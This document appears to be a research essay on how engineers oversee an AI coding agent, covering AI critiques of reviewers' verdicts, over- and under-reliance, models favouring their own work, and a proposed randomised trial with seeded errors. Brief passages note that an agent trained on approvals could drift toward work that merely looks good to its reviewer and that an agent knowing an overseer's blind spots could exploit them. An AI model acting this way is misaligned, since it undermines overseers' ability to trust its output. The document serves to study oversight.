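Asking the agent for evidence should cut down on invented bugs. It could attach a test that fails when a customer pays at 00:03, rather than just writing that the date logic looks fragile. The engineer can run that test in a few seconds, but she should still check what it does, because a critic can mistake its own error for a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and it reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. Similarly, an agent could run its midnight test in the wrong time zone and blame the engineer's code.

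A strict rule about evidence can exclude real problems that are hard to prove. Under such a rule, the conference's critic hardly ever alleged a misunderstanding. Similarly, a function may be impossible to maintain without failing any test. The company could let the agent raise one such concern per change, labelled as an opinion. Keeping the number low also makes sense because reviewers at the conference acted on a larger share of the comments when they received fewer.

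Even a polite, well-argued comment can lead to a needless change. The engineer might rewrite a good test because replying would take longer, or reject a sound change to be safe. If the company records her verdict before and after the critique, it can later count how many reversals were right. Suppose 30 reversals stopped 12 bad changes and held up 18 good ones. The company could then weigh the benefit of stopping the bad changes against the harm done by the delays, which it couldn't do without a record of her first verdict.

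### When people defer to the critic, and when they ignore it

Penda's clinicians mostly erred by ignoring good advice. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the tool's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly followed it in 57.3 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

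In tests of AI oversight, people have made the opposite mistake. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three answers suggested by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale.

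Overall accuracy barely moved. Groups of three got 62.5 per cent right alone and 61.7 per cent right with the suggestions, while Sonnet alone got 65.3 per cent. But the suggestions changed which questions people got right. The published percentages work out like this for every 1,000 questions:

| | People alone | People who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
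| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |

With the suggestions, people avoided 48 mistakes that Sonnet didn't make. But they also failed to correct Sonnet in 56 of the 127 cases where they would have done so without the suggestions. This loss is serious, even though overall accuracy changed little, because an overseer is there mainly to correct the AI. The researchers don't claim that the suggestions caused the difference, but the same thing happened with a second kind of assistance, which used Google's Gemini.

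The suggested answers seem to have been persuasive even when wrong. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about deception and 16 per cent on questions about values. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. People couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply following it.

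The order of events may explain part of the contrast with Penda. The clinicians had already written something down when the alert appeared, so following it meant changing their minds, whereas the people in the oversight study saw the AI's answers before committing to their own. The groups also differed in many other ways. For example, the clinicians were busy professionals with a patient waiting, and the others were paid online raters. But asking the engineer to record her verdict first takes almost no effort and preserves her independent judgement for later study.

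What the critic shows the overseer also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of a similar problem with critiques, that people may always defer to an AI that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In the invoice example, the agent should show evidence, such as a failing midnight test, and leave out verdicts such as "I would reject this change, 92 per cent confident".

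Employers can also push people into deferring. Penda showed clinicians how many red alerts they left unresolved compared with their colleagues, and these rankings, together with coaching, seem to have worked. In the later trial, with no incentives, few clinicians followed the advice fully, so some encouragement may be necessary. But if a manager ranks engineers by how often they follow the agent's advice, the engineers no longer really make the decision. The company should instead expect a short written answer to every comment, and treat "no, because the test server runs on London time" as just as good as a correction.

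### Combining the two verdicts automatically

If people and AI make different mistakes, a company might hope to combine their verdicts by formula instead of asking anyone to read a critique. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *Ω* the share of questions where the person is right and the AI wrong, and *R* the share where the AI is right and the person wrong. The person's accuracy is then *A* + *Ω* − *R*. A referee who picked the right verdict whenever either one was right would score *A* + *Ω*.

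With Sonnet and people working alone, *A* was 65.3 per cent, *Ω* 12.7 and *R* 15.5. That gives 62.5 per cent for the people and 78.0 for the perfect referee, so there is a lot to gain in principle. But it is hard to know whom to believe on a given question. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

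Other attempts have done slightly better. Jain and colleagues got better results by using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings than by using either alone, but only on fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone on a broader set of tasks. On those tasks, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, which left less room for improvement.

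A company shouldn't expect a formula to replace a conversation about the change, but the research gives a good reason to keep people involved. People's mistakes correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's mistakes correlated with Gemini's at 0.60. For these questions, a human reviewer added more to one AI than a second AI did.

### Whether the agent favours its own work

When the agent reviews a change that an engineer wrote by hand, it may mark her down for doing the job differently from how it would have. Its reviews would then be worst when the engineer had something to teach it, which is probably still common. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

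More capable models won't necessarily be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce models' bias towards their own work and sometimes made it worse.

The bias varies in strength. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, but a judge's character did affect the scores it gave. If the supplier updates the agent, its critiques may become harsher or kinder even though the engineers' work hasn't changed, so the company should record which version wrote each critique.

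The Penda data may contain some of the same bias. Physicians found 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, while GPT-4.1 found 21.5 per cent fewer when it rated the visits. The tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same developer, so GPT-4.1 may have rated notes more favourably when a related model had prompted them. It may also have rated more consistently than the physicians did, and the study's data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

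A company can use old bugs to test whether its agent favors its own work. It collects pairs of fixes, one by an engineer and one by the agent, where hidden tests show that the engineer's is better. It removes the names and asks the agent which fix it would approve, then asks again with the order reversed. If the agent picks its own fix in 14 of 20 pairs, its criticism of engineers' changes deserves very little weight. The company should run the same test on pairs where the agent's fix is better, because an agent that always prefers the engineer's work is no use as a critic either.

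A critic from another supplier might be less biased toward the agent's style. It wouldn't be fully independent, since the correlation between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60. It is still worth trying for important changes, with an engineer making the final decision.

### What the agent learns about the engineer

By critiquing a reviewer's work repeatedly, an agent can learn which comments she accepts, which bugs she overlooks and perhaps how her verdicts change late in the day. This could help them predict each other better. For example, an agent that knew she insisted on midnight tests could write one without being asked.

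Models can match people's judgements fairly well on average. In the Penda study, two physicians rating a patient's history on a five-point scale were within one point of each other in 77.8 per cent of cases, while GPT-4.1 and a physician were in 87.0 per cent. This measure is lenient, because a rater who stays near the middle of the scale will often be within a point of everybody. Agreement on whether there was an error at all was weak, at 0.26 between physicians and 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

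Matching a typical physician is also easier than predicting a particular one. A model may predict that an engineer will be more rational than she is, applying the same standard to every change and never tiring. In practice, she may skim her thirtieth change of the afternoon, or approve a fix because she is sick of arguing about it. The study of exam questions found that models also have trouble predicting what is difficult for people.

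The company can measure this by having the agent give a probability that the engineer will approve a change, before she decides. A simple score, where lower is better, is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. If she approves 90 per cent of changes, an agent that always answers 0.9 will score (0.9 × 0.1²) + (0.1 × 0.9²), or 0.09. Only a score below that would show that the agent can predict her decisions from more than her overall approval rate. Comparing the first and last ten changes of each block would show whether the agent fails to account for changes in how careful she is.

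Knowledge of an overseer's blind spots helps oversight only if the AI is cooperative.

### Reading the records or training on them

An agent can use what it learns about an engineer by reading it during a task or by training on it. If the agent reads past critiques from a file, an engineer can correct or delete the file. Training changes the model itself, just as the drilling robot's program changed its policy after every swap. Nobody can open a language model and delete only the lesson about noon tests, so that lesson will remain in later sessions.

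Training on the records has advantages over keeping lessons in a file. A file takes up space in every session, and the agent may read a lesson without applying it to a slightly different bug. A supplier that trained on thousands of critiques could build a critic with fewer false alarms. OpenAI used people's feedback to train its code critics in 2024. A company that withholds its records gives up some of that improvement.

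The main argument against it is that human verdicts contain mistakes. Shi and colleagues warn that errors people make under time pressure can end up in the AI system, and that training can reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good. The worry is not just theoretical, since McAleese and colleagues found errors in "flawless" training data.

Suppose an engineer approves 97 per cent of changes with a short noon test but only 94 per cent of those with a fiddly midnight test, because the longer test gives her more to object to. Training that rewarded approvals would push the agent towards noon tests. The agent could adapt to what she approves without intending to deceive her, and her approval would then be weaker evidence that the code works. The same training would spoil any old bugs the company had kept back as tests, because the agent might recognise them.

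On balance, the company should keep records of named people's verdicts out of training and check that its contract with the supplier requires this. It can still share some of what it learns, such as a past bug, the code that caused it and a test that exposes it. These would teach the agent about midnight payments without showing who missed the bug. The company should share only cases it no longer needs for testing.

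Keeping the records out of training doesn't help if the agent that writes the changes can read them while it works. That agent needs to know that the refund code depends on the invoice date, but not what each reviewer tends to miss. The company can run the critic in a separate session that gives it one change and one verdict at a time and no access to the engineer's history.

The critic's feedback will then be less tailored to each overseer. For example, it can't remind an engineer that she has missed three time-zone bugs since June. She can keep a list of the bugs she has missed and read it before she opens the queue.

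## Checking that trust matches reliability

After an engineer fixes a bug by hand and has the agent criticise her fix, she may well trust the agent more or less than before. Either shift could be an improvement, depending on how reliable the agent is and what she does when its next code change reaches her queue.

### What to measure

Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the engineer accepts the agent's change. The two can easily differ. She might report that she barely trusts the agent and still approve everything because her queue is long. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the kind of work she is reviewing.

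*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 experiments that compared people's reliance on an AI with whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't show this either, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will appear to rely on it appropriately without having judged anything.

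Two rates give a better check of whether a person's trust matches an AI's reliability. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, a test has to measure both, since a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts a wrong output.

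Suppose an engineer reviews 100 changes before a swap and 100 similar ones after it. Each time, 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right changes accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong changes accepted | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 88 |

Whether she has improved depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does harm *m* and a needless rejection does harm *r*, her mistakes do 5*m* of harm before the swap and 2*m* + 10*r* after it. The swap has helped if 3*m* is larger than 10*r*, that is, if a missed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

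Suppose each needless rejection wastes half an hour. If a missed refund bug takes the support team eight hours to sort out, the engineer's mistakes used to waste 40 hours and now waste 21. But if the errors she misses are button typos that take 20 minutes each to fix, the wasted time rises from 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours 40 minutes. She has become better at reviewing refund code but worse at reviewing button labels. Counting her correct decisions wouldn't show this, because the count falls from 95 to 88 in both cases.

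The example also includes only ten wrong changes. If the swap had no effect, a gap as large as 5 against 2 would still occur by chance about a third of the time, but a gap as large as 0 against 10 needless rejections would occur less than once in 500 times. The company could therefore be much surer that she had started to reject good changes than that she had got better at catching bad ones.

She may also have become stricter without becoming more skilled. A stricter reviewer starts by rejecting the changes she already doubted, so she blocks a few more bad ones along with some good ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the general willingness to follow advice from the ability to tell whether it is right. The company can separate them too by having her write down the probability that each change is right. It then takes every pair of one right and one wrong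 change and counts how often she gave the right one the higher probability. If that happens in 80 per cent of pairs both before and after the swap, only her strictness has changed.

Real data show the same tension. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 244 people each made 24 judgements about art with advice from an AI, which was wrong five times. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

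### Training that kept trust high

No training study seems to have measured these two rates before and after a role swap. The closest is *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), an experiment on trust in which nobody swapped roles. In it, 30 teams photographed targets from a simulated drone. In each team, one participant was the navigator and another was the photographer. Both believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

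Ten teams received each kind of training:

- Control training consisted of slides about the job and a guided practice mission.
- Coordination training used a pilot that sent or asked for essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to get its teammates into the habit of sharing early.
- Calibration training warned people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher told them to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

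The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Some were equipment failures, such as a dead screen or a cut communication link. Others were errors by the pilot, which failed to understand messages or applied the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot sent messages saying that the drone was on course.

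The coordination teams overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams did (*p* = 0.024) and took their photographs faster (*p* = 0.007). Neither coordination training nor calibration training made a significant difference to equipment failures. The calibration teams didn't perform significantly better than the control teams on any of these measures.

Calibration training did affect stated trust. In teams that received it, agreement with "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, and ended higher than in the coordination teams (*p* = 0.049) and the control teams (*p* = 0.002). Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly.

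The teams that coped best with the pilot's failures trusted it less than the teams that had learned to expect them. Johnson and colleagues interpret the latter teams' steady trust as a sign of calibration, since people who expect mistakes have less reason to feel let down. But participants gave their final answers just after a mission in which the pilot had sent them false reports, so lower trust might have been more accurate. The study had no independent measure of how much trust the pilot deserved, so we can't tell whether their trust was calibrated.

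The participants also had no other way to fly the drone, so they had to rely on the pilot however little they trusted it. An engineer can reject a change, so her trust has more influence over what happens. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a swap by a trust survey. It also suggests an easy experiment for the twelve engineers' company, which could have the agent list its assumptions and test results without being asked.

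### After people try the task themselves

Several experiments had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's, which is a small version of doing the agent's task first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, its answer appeared beside the photographs. In another, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

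Kokje and colleagues report that deciding first reduced over-reliance from 2.1 to 0.9 per cent of all decisions. But this counts only cases where people saw the AI's answer. In a further 1.9 per cent of decisions, people had already made the AI's mistake themselves, so no disagreement arose and they got no second look. Including those cases, the published percentages work out like this:

| | AI's answer shown at once | Own decision first |
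|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people ended up agreeing with | 28% | 38% |
| Right AI answers that people ended up rejecting | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Correct decisions overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people decided first, their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. An engineer who finds that she and the agent both wrote a noon test could likewise take the match as confirmation, which is another reason to run the hidden tests.

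People were fairly discerning when the AI contradicted them, switching to its answer in about 59 per cent of cases where it was right and 16 per cent where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues found more stubbornness across ten datasets, including medical images, deepfakes and product reviews. People who had already decided adopted correct opposing advice only 34 per cent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. People may be more attached to a fix they spent two hours on than to a judgment they made after glancing at two faces.

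Berger and colleagues propose that when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer should break the tie. This raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong and the first reviewer disagreed with it, the second reviewer sided against the AI only 47 per cent of the time. A company that worries mainly about missed errors shouldn't let the second reviewer automatically overrule the first.

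Another way to keep people independent is to have them work on parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who did this showed less sign of over-reliance than people who saw the AI's top two answers. But they were 25 percentage points less accurate on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, so hiding the AI's answer didn't clearly help people catch its errors.

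### After people see the AI fail

People rely on an AI less after watching it fail, but they don't seem to adjust by the right amount. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

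The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, from the most to the least reliable version of the AI. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a turn with it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The value of a turn therefore fell by 20 cents between the best and worst versions, while the average bid fell by 6. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions to the AI and may have doubted that they could do it well. But they seem to have undervalued the most reliable version far more than the least reliable one.

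Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. But failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, so attitudes again didn't match behaviour.

A sudden fall in quality is harder to cope with. Liu also reanalysed a chess study in which the AI's advice went from 80 per cent good to 20 per cent good after the twentieth of thirty decisions. About 70 per cent of people's final moves were good before the change, compared with 21 per cent in the next five decisions and 33 per cent in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice caused the fall. If a supplier's update made the coding agent worse at dates, the decline would probably be much smaller and harder to notice.

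Immediate feedback may not be enough to correct misplaced trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to a drug. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome straight away, but generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that too.

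One likely reason is that the physicians' trust affected the evidence they saw. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 25 of the 30 patients labelled as highly sensitive and to 15 of the other 30. On average, 18.5 patients will recover in the first group and 13.5 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. She would have to compare treated with untreated patients in each group to find out that the labels were wrong.

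Code review can produce the same illusion. If the agent marks a change as low risk, an engineer may give it one minute instead of four, find nothing, and conclude that the agent judges risk well. The company could have her fully review a few randomly chosen changes that the agent marked as low risk, without showing her the mark.

Better self-knowledge doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a study of 249 people that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people who had misjudged their own performance about a third more accurate in judging it. But they were no better at getting the right answer when the AI was wrong (estimated change −1.4 percentage points, 95 per cent interval −8.9 to 6.0).

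### After the AI criticises them

Nobody appears to have tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately after it has criticised their work. The nearest evidence concerns tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked with versions of an AI that flattered them to different degrees. They rated their trust in an "objective" version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also rated the objective version lower on respect and satisfaction, but talked to it for about as long as the ordinary one.

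These ratings suggest that an engineer might mark the agent down for blunt comments about her noon test even when the comments are right, but they don't show that anyone ignored good advice. To find out whether she ignores good advice, the company would have to see which of the agent's next few comments she dismisses and check how many of those were correct.

### How a swap can push trust the wrong way

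An engineer who finds the agent's task hard may come to defer to it too much. Suppose she spends two hours failing to fix the invoice bug, and the agent then fixes it in three minutes. She might still be able to see that a finished change breaks refunds, because recognising a fault can be much easier than writing the fix. But she could easily conclude from her failure that she isn't qualified to reject the agent's work.

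A veteran may instead come to trust the agent too little. She fixes the bug in twenty minutes, sees that the agent missed something obvious, and starts to reject sound changes because she would have written them differently. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes the risk that confident people will ignore an AI that is right, as well as the risk that unconfident people will follow one that is wrong.

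Skill at a task doesn't protect people from relying on AI too much or too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help and found that a team's skill at the questions didn't predict how well it used the AI. One strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much, while middling teams struck the best balance.

Self-confidence can also reinforce itself. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who declined an AI's advice felt more confident in themselves after the task, while those who asked for it felt more confident in the AI. But participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A company avoids this problem in its own results if it assigns role swaps instead of letting people choose them.

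A friendly session can raise trust for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a flattering model had more confidence in its ability and integrity. An agent that praises an engineer's fix and thanks her for the lesson could have the same effect. People who swapped jobs with the drilling robot also came to trust it more, but that robot had learned what they wanted. A coding agent that keeps nothing from the session will be no more reliable in the next one.

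These distortions should show up differently in an engineer's reviews. Her rate of over-reliance will rise if she defers too much, and her rate of under-reliance will rise if she has become dismissive. If she merely enjoyed the session, she may report more trust while both rates stay the same, which does no harm until she starts checking less.

The simplest correction is to show her the agent's record on the kind of change she has just practised, alongside her own two rates. The record has to be accurate and come from the current version of the agent. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers overstated or understated an AI's accuracy to the people using it. People followed the AI more when the stated figure was higher, although its real accuracy never changed.

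## Running a trial that can show whether swapping works

If a company started swapping roles and its engineers then caught more bugs, the company wouldn't know why. The engineers might have improved with practice, the agent might have changed, or any other training might have helped as much. Most of the medical studies left these explanations open because they had no comparison group or relied on participants' ratings of themselves. A trial can rule most of them out by assigning people at random and giving everyone the same hours of training.

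### Six groups with equal hours

One trial can test both halves of the swap. The organisers randomise each engineer twice, once to decide whether they take turns at the agent's task and once to decide whether they get critiques from the agent, which makes four groups. Two more groups test other uses of the time. Everyone gets 14 hours of training over twelve weeks, in two seven-hour slots. Seven hours is enough to fix three past bugs by hand, with feedback on each.

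| Group | First seven hours | Second seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full swap | Fixes past bugs by hand | Gets the agent's critique of her verdicts |
| Turns only | Fixes past bugs by hand | Ordinary review with feedback |
| Critique only | Ordinary review with feedback | Gets the agent's critique of her verdicts |
| Neither | Ordinary review with feedback | Ordinary review with feedback |
| Documentation | Studies a record of the agent's failures | Ordinary review with feedback |
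| Drills | Hunts for seeded errors, then sees the answers | Ordinary review with feedback |

In ordinary review with feedback, engineers judge past changes and then learn how each turned out. The critique groups do the same with the same changes, but the agent comments on their verdicts before they see the outcomes. No one gets the agent's comments during the tests, so the trial measures what engineers have learned rather than how well they review with help.

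If an engineer can absorb the documentation in an hour, she should spend the other six on ordinary review, because a short document is useful mainly for the time it leaves for other things. The drills group has an unfair advantage because the tests, like the drills, use seeded errors, so at least half the test errors should be of kinds the drills didn't cover.

This arrangement is a factorial trial with two groups added. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to analyse the first four groups. The more efficient one compares everyone who had turns with everyone who didn't, then does the same for critiques, so each engineer counts towards both comparisons. It assumes that turns have the same effect with or without critiques. The other compares single groups, which avoids the assumption but needs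 more people.

The companies have to choose their main question before they recruit. They can test whether each half works, or whether the halves work better together than their separate effects would suggest. The second question is about an interaction, and detecting one takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from one half. Kahan and colleagues warn that a trial generally can't be designed to answer both questions well.

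Engineers may also avoid the work they are assigned. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, had 57 developers submit their own tasks, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The people running a swapping trial should therefore choose the bugs themselves, and count all engineers in the group they were assigned to, even if they skip half their turns. They should also count the reviews each group gives up, since the naval teams lost more from missed practice than they gained from cross-training.

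### Scoring forecasts of the agent

To measure how well engineers predict the agent, the organisers can ask for the probability that it will fail a particular hidden test. They then use the score suggested earlier for the agent's forecasts of an engineer's verdicts, which statisticians call the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0:

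| Bug | Forecast of failure | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice has the wrong date after midnight | 0.7 | Failed | 0.09 |
| Refund is in the wrong currency | 0.2 | Passed | 0.04 |
| Receipt goes to an old address | 0.6 | Passed | 0.36 |
| Button label has a typo | 0.1 | Passed | 0.01 |

The engineer's average score is 0.125, and lower is better. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Someone who knew only that the agent fails a quarter of the time and always answered 0.25 would score about 0.19. She beat both, but four forecasts are far too few to show that she can do it again.

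A language model's forecasts could provide a third comparison. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a predictor of AI systems' benchmark results that started from a language model's estimates. The predictor scored 0.199 on 39 cases before it received any answers. If a model's forecasts of the coding agent are as good as the trained engineers', the company doesn't need hand-written fixes to get forecasts.

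Brier scores are hard to compare when the failure rate changes, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists such comparisons among the common mistakes. Suppose an update cuts the agent's failures from 30 to 10 per cent. A person who always forecasts the average will improve from 0.21 to 0.09 without knowing anything about individual bugs. Dividing the engineer's score by the score from always forecasting the average, then subtracting the result from 1, corrects for this. In the example above, this gives 1 − 0.125/0.1875, or 0.33. Zero would mean her forecasts were no better than always forecasting the average.

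An engineer may forecast an agent's behaviour well without understanding the agent. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people who fully understood an algorithm's aim predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5 per cent of the time. But 8 per cent of participants got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right with little or no understanding of its aim. Engineers should therefore give a short reason with each forecast, and the trial should include some bugs unlike any in the training, because a rule of thumb that happened to work in training is more likely to fail on them.

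### Scoring the errors they catch

A hit means rejecting a flawed change, and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one. Over-reliance is 100 per cent minus the hit rate, and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems as overseers, uses signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's skill from her strictness. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well she tells flawed changes from sound ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects a change, and a lower value means she rejects more readily. The formulas are:

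*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, −1.28 for 10 per cent, 0.39 for 65 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. Suppose an engineer's results change like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50% | 65% |
| False alarms | 10% | 20% |
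| *d′* | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| *c* | 0.64 | 0.23 |

She catches more bad changes only because she rejects more changes overall. She is no better at telling good changes from bad, and a manager could probably have got the same result by telling her to be stricter. If her false-alarm rate had stayed at 10 per cent, *d′* would have risen to 1.67.

Something like this seems to have happened with Bad News, an online game in which players act as someone who spreads misinformation. The game loosely resembles a swap, since players do the job of the people whose output they later judge. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a reanalysis of five experiments on such training, which found that it changed people's bias but not their ability to tell true posts from false ones. The study's own data showed the same pattern, with players becoming more inclined to call any post false.

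Even that shift may depend on which items people see first. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study in India, swapped the headlines used before and after the game for half the players. Overall, neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. A shift towards answering "false" appeared only among players who saw the headlines in the order an earlier study had used, and the evidence for it was indecisive.

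In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested how well 32 US government analysts could tell photographs from AI-generated images. Half saw set A before a 30-minute lesson and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mainly because analysts got better at recognising real photographs. In earlier work that Kamali and colleagues cite, training had made people better at spotting fake faces but worse at recognising real ones. A code-review trial can easily use the same two-set design.

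*d′* cannot be calculated when an engineer catches every error or never raises a false alarm, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. An engineer who catches all ten seeded errors is therefore scored as catching 95 per cent.

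### Seeding errors that the agent would make

The best seeded errors are ones the agent has really made, but a company's list of known errors leaves out those that nobody noticed. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that people had found in a model's code with bugs that contractors inserted on purpose. The natural bugs were usually easier to spot, since someone had already found them. The inserted bugs were more severe on average but weren't typical of the model's mistakes. It is sensible to use both kinds and report the results for each separately. The most useful natural errors are those that passed review and caused trouble later.

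If the company asks an AI to write the errors, it should give the AI a record of real ones. In *Synthetic Students* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to put student-like bugs into working code. Without guidance, 68.8 per cent of its bugs were of kinds missing from the records of real student errors. This share fell to 9.6 per cent when the prompt included the frequency of each kind, and to 6.4 per cent when it listed the kinds.

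The trial needs a pilot to check how hard each error is to catch, because an error that everyone catches before training can't reveal an improvement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught five textbook bugs in every run, but anywhere from none to all of the bugs that required knowledge of the business. The set of errors should also include omissions, such as forgetting the receipts already waiting to go out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

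Seeded errors should be rare as well as realistic. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2 per cent of items contained one than when 50 per cent did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data, along with fewer false alarms when targets were rare. A half-day test in which every second change is bad would therefore be a poor measure of how well engineers catch errors in their normal work. The company can spread ten seeded errors over four weeks, among the roughly 600 changes each engineer reviews. The release system must stop any seeded change that an engineer approves.

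*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airport scanners already project pictures of guns and bombs onto images of real luggage and then give the screener feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether such planted targets make people better at finding rare ones. If they do, a test with seeded errors would also improve the performance it is meant to measure. All six groups should therefore get the same number of seeded errors during tests, and nobody should get feedback until the test is over.

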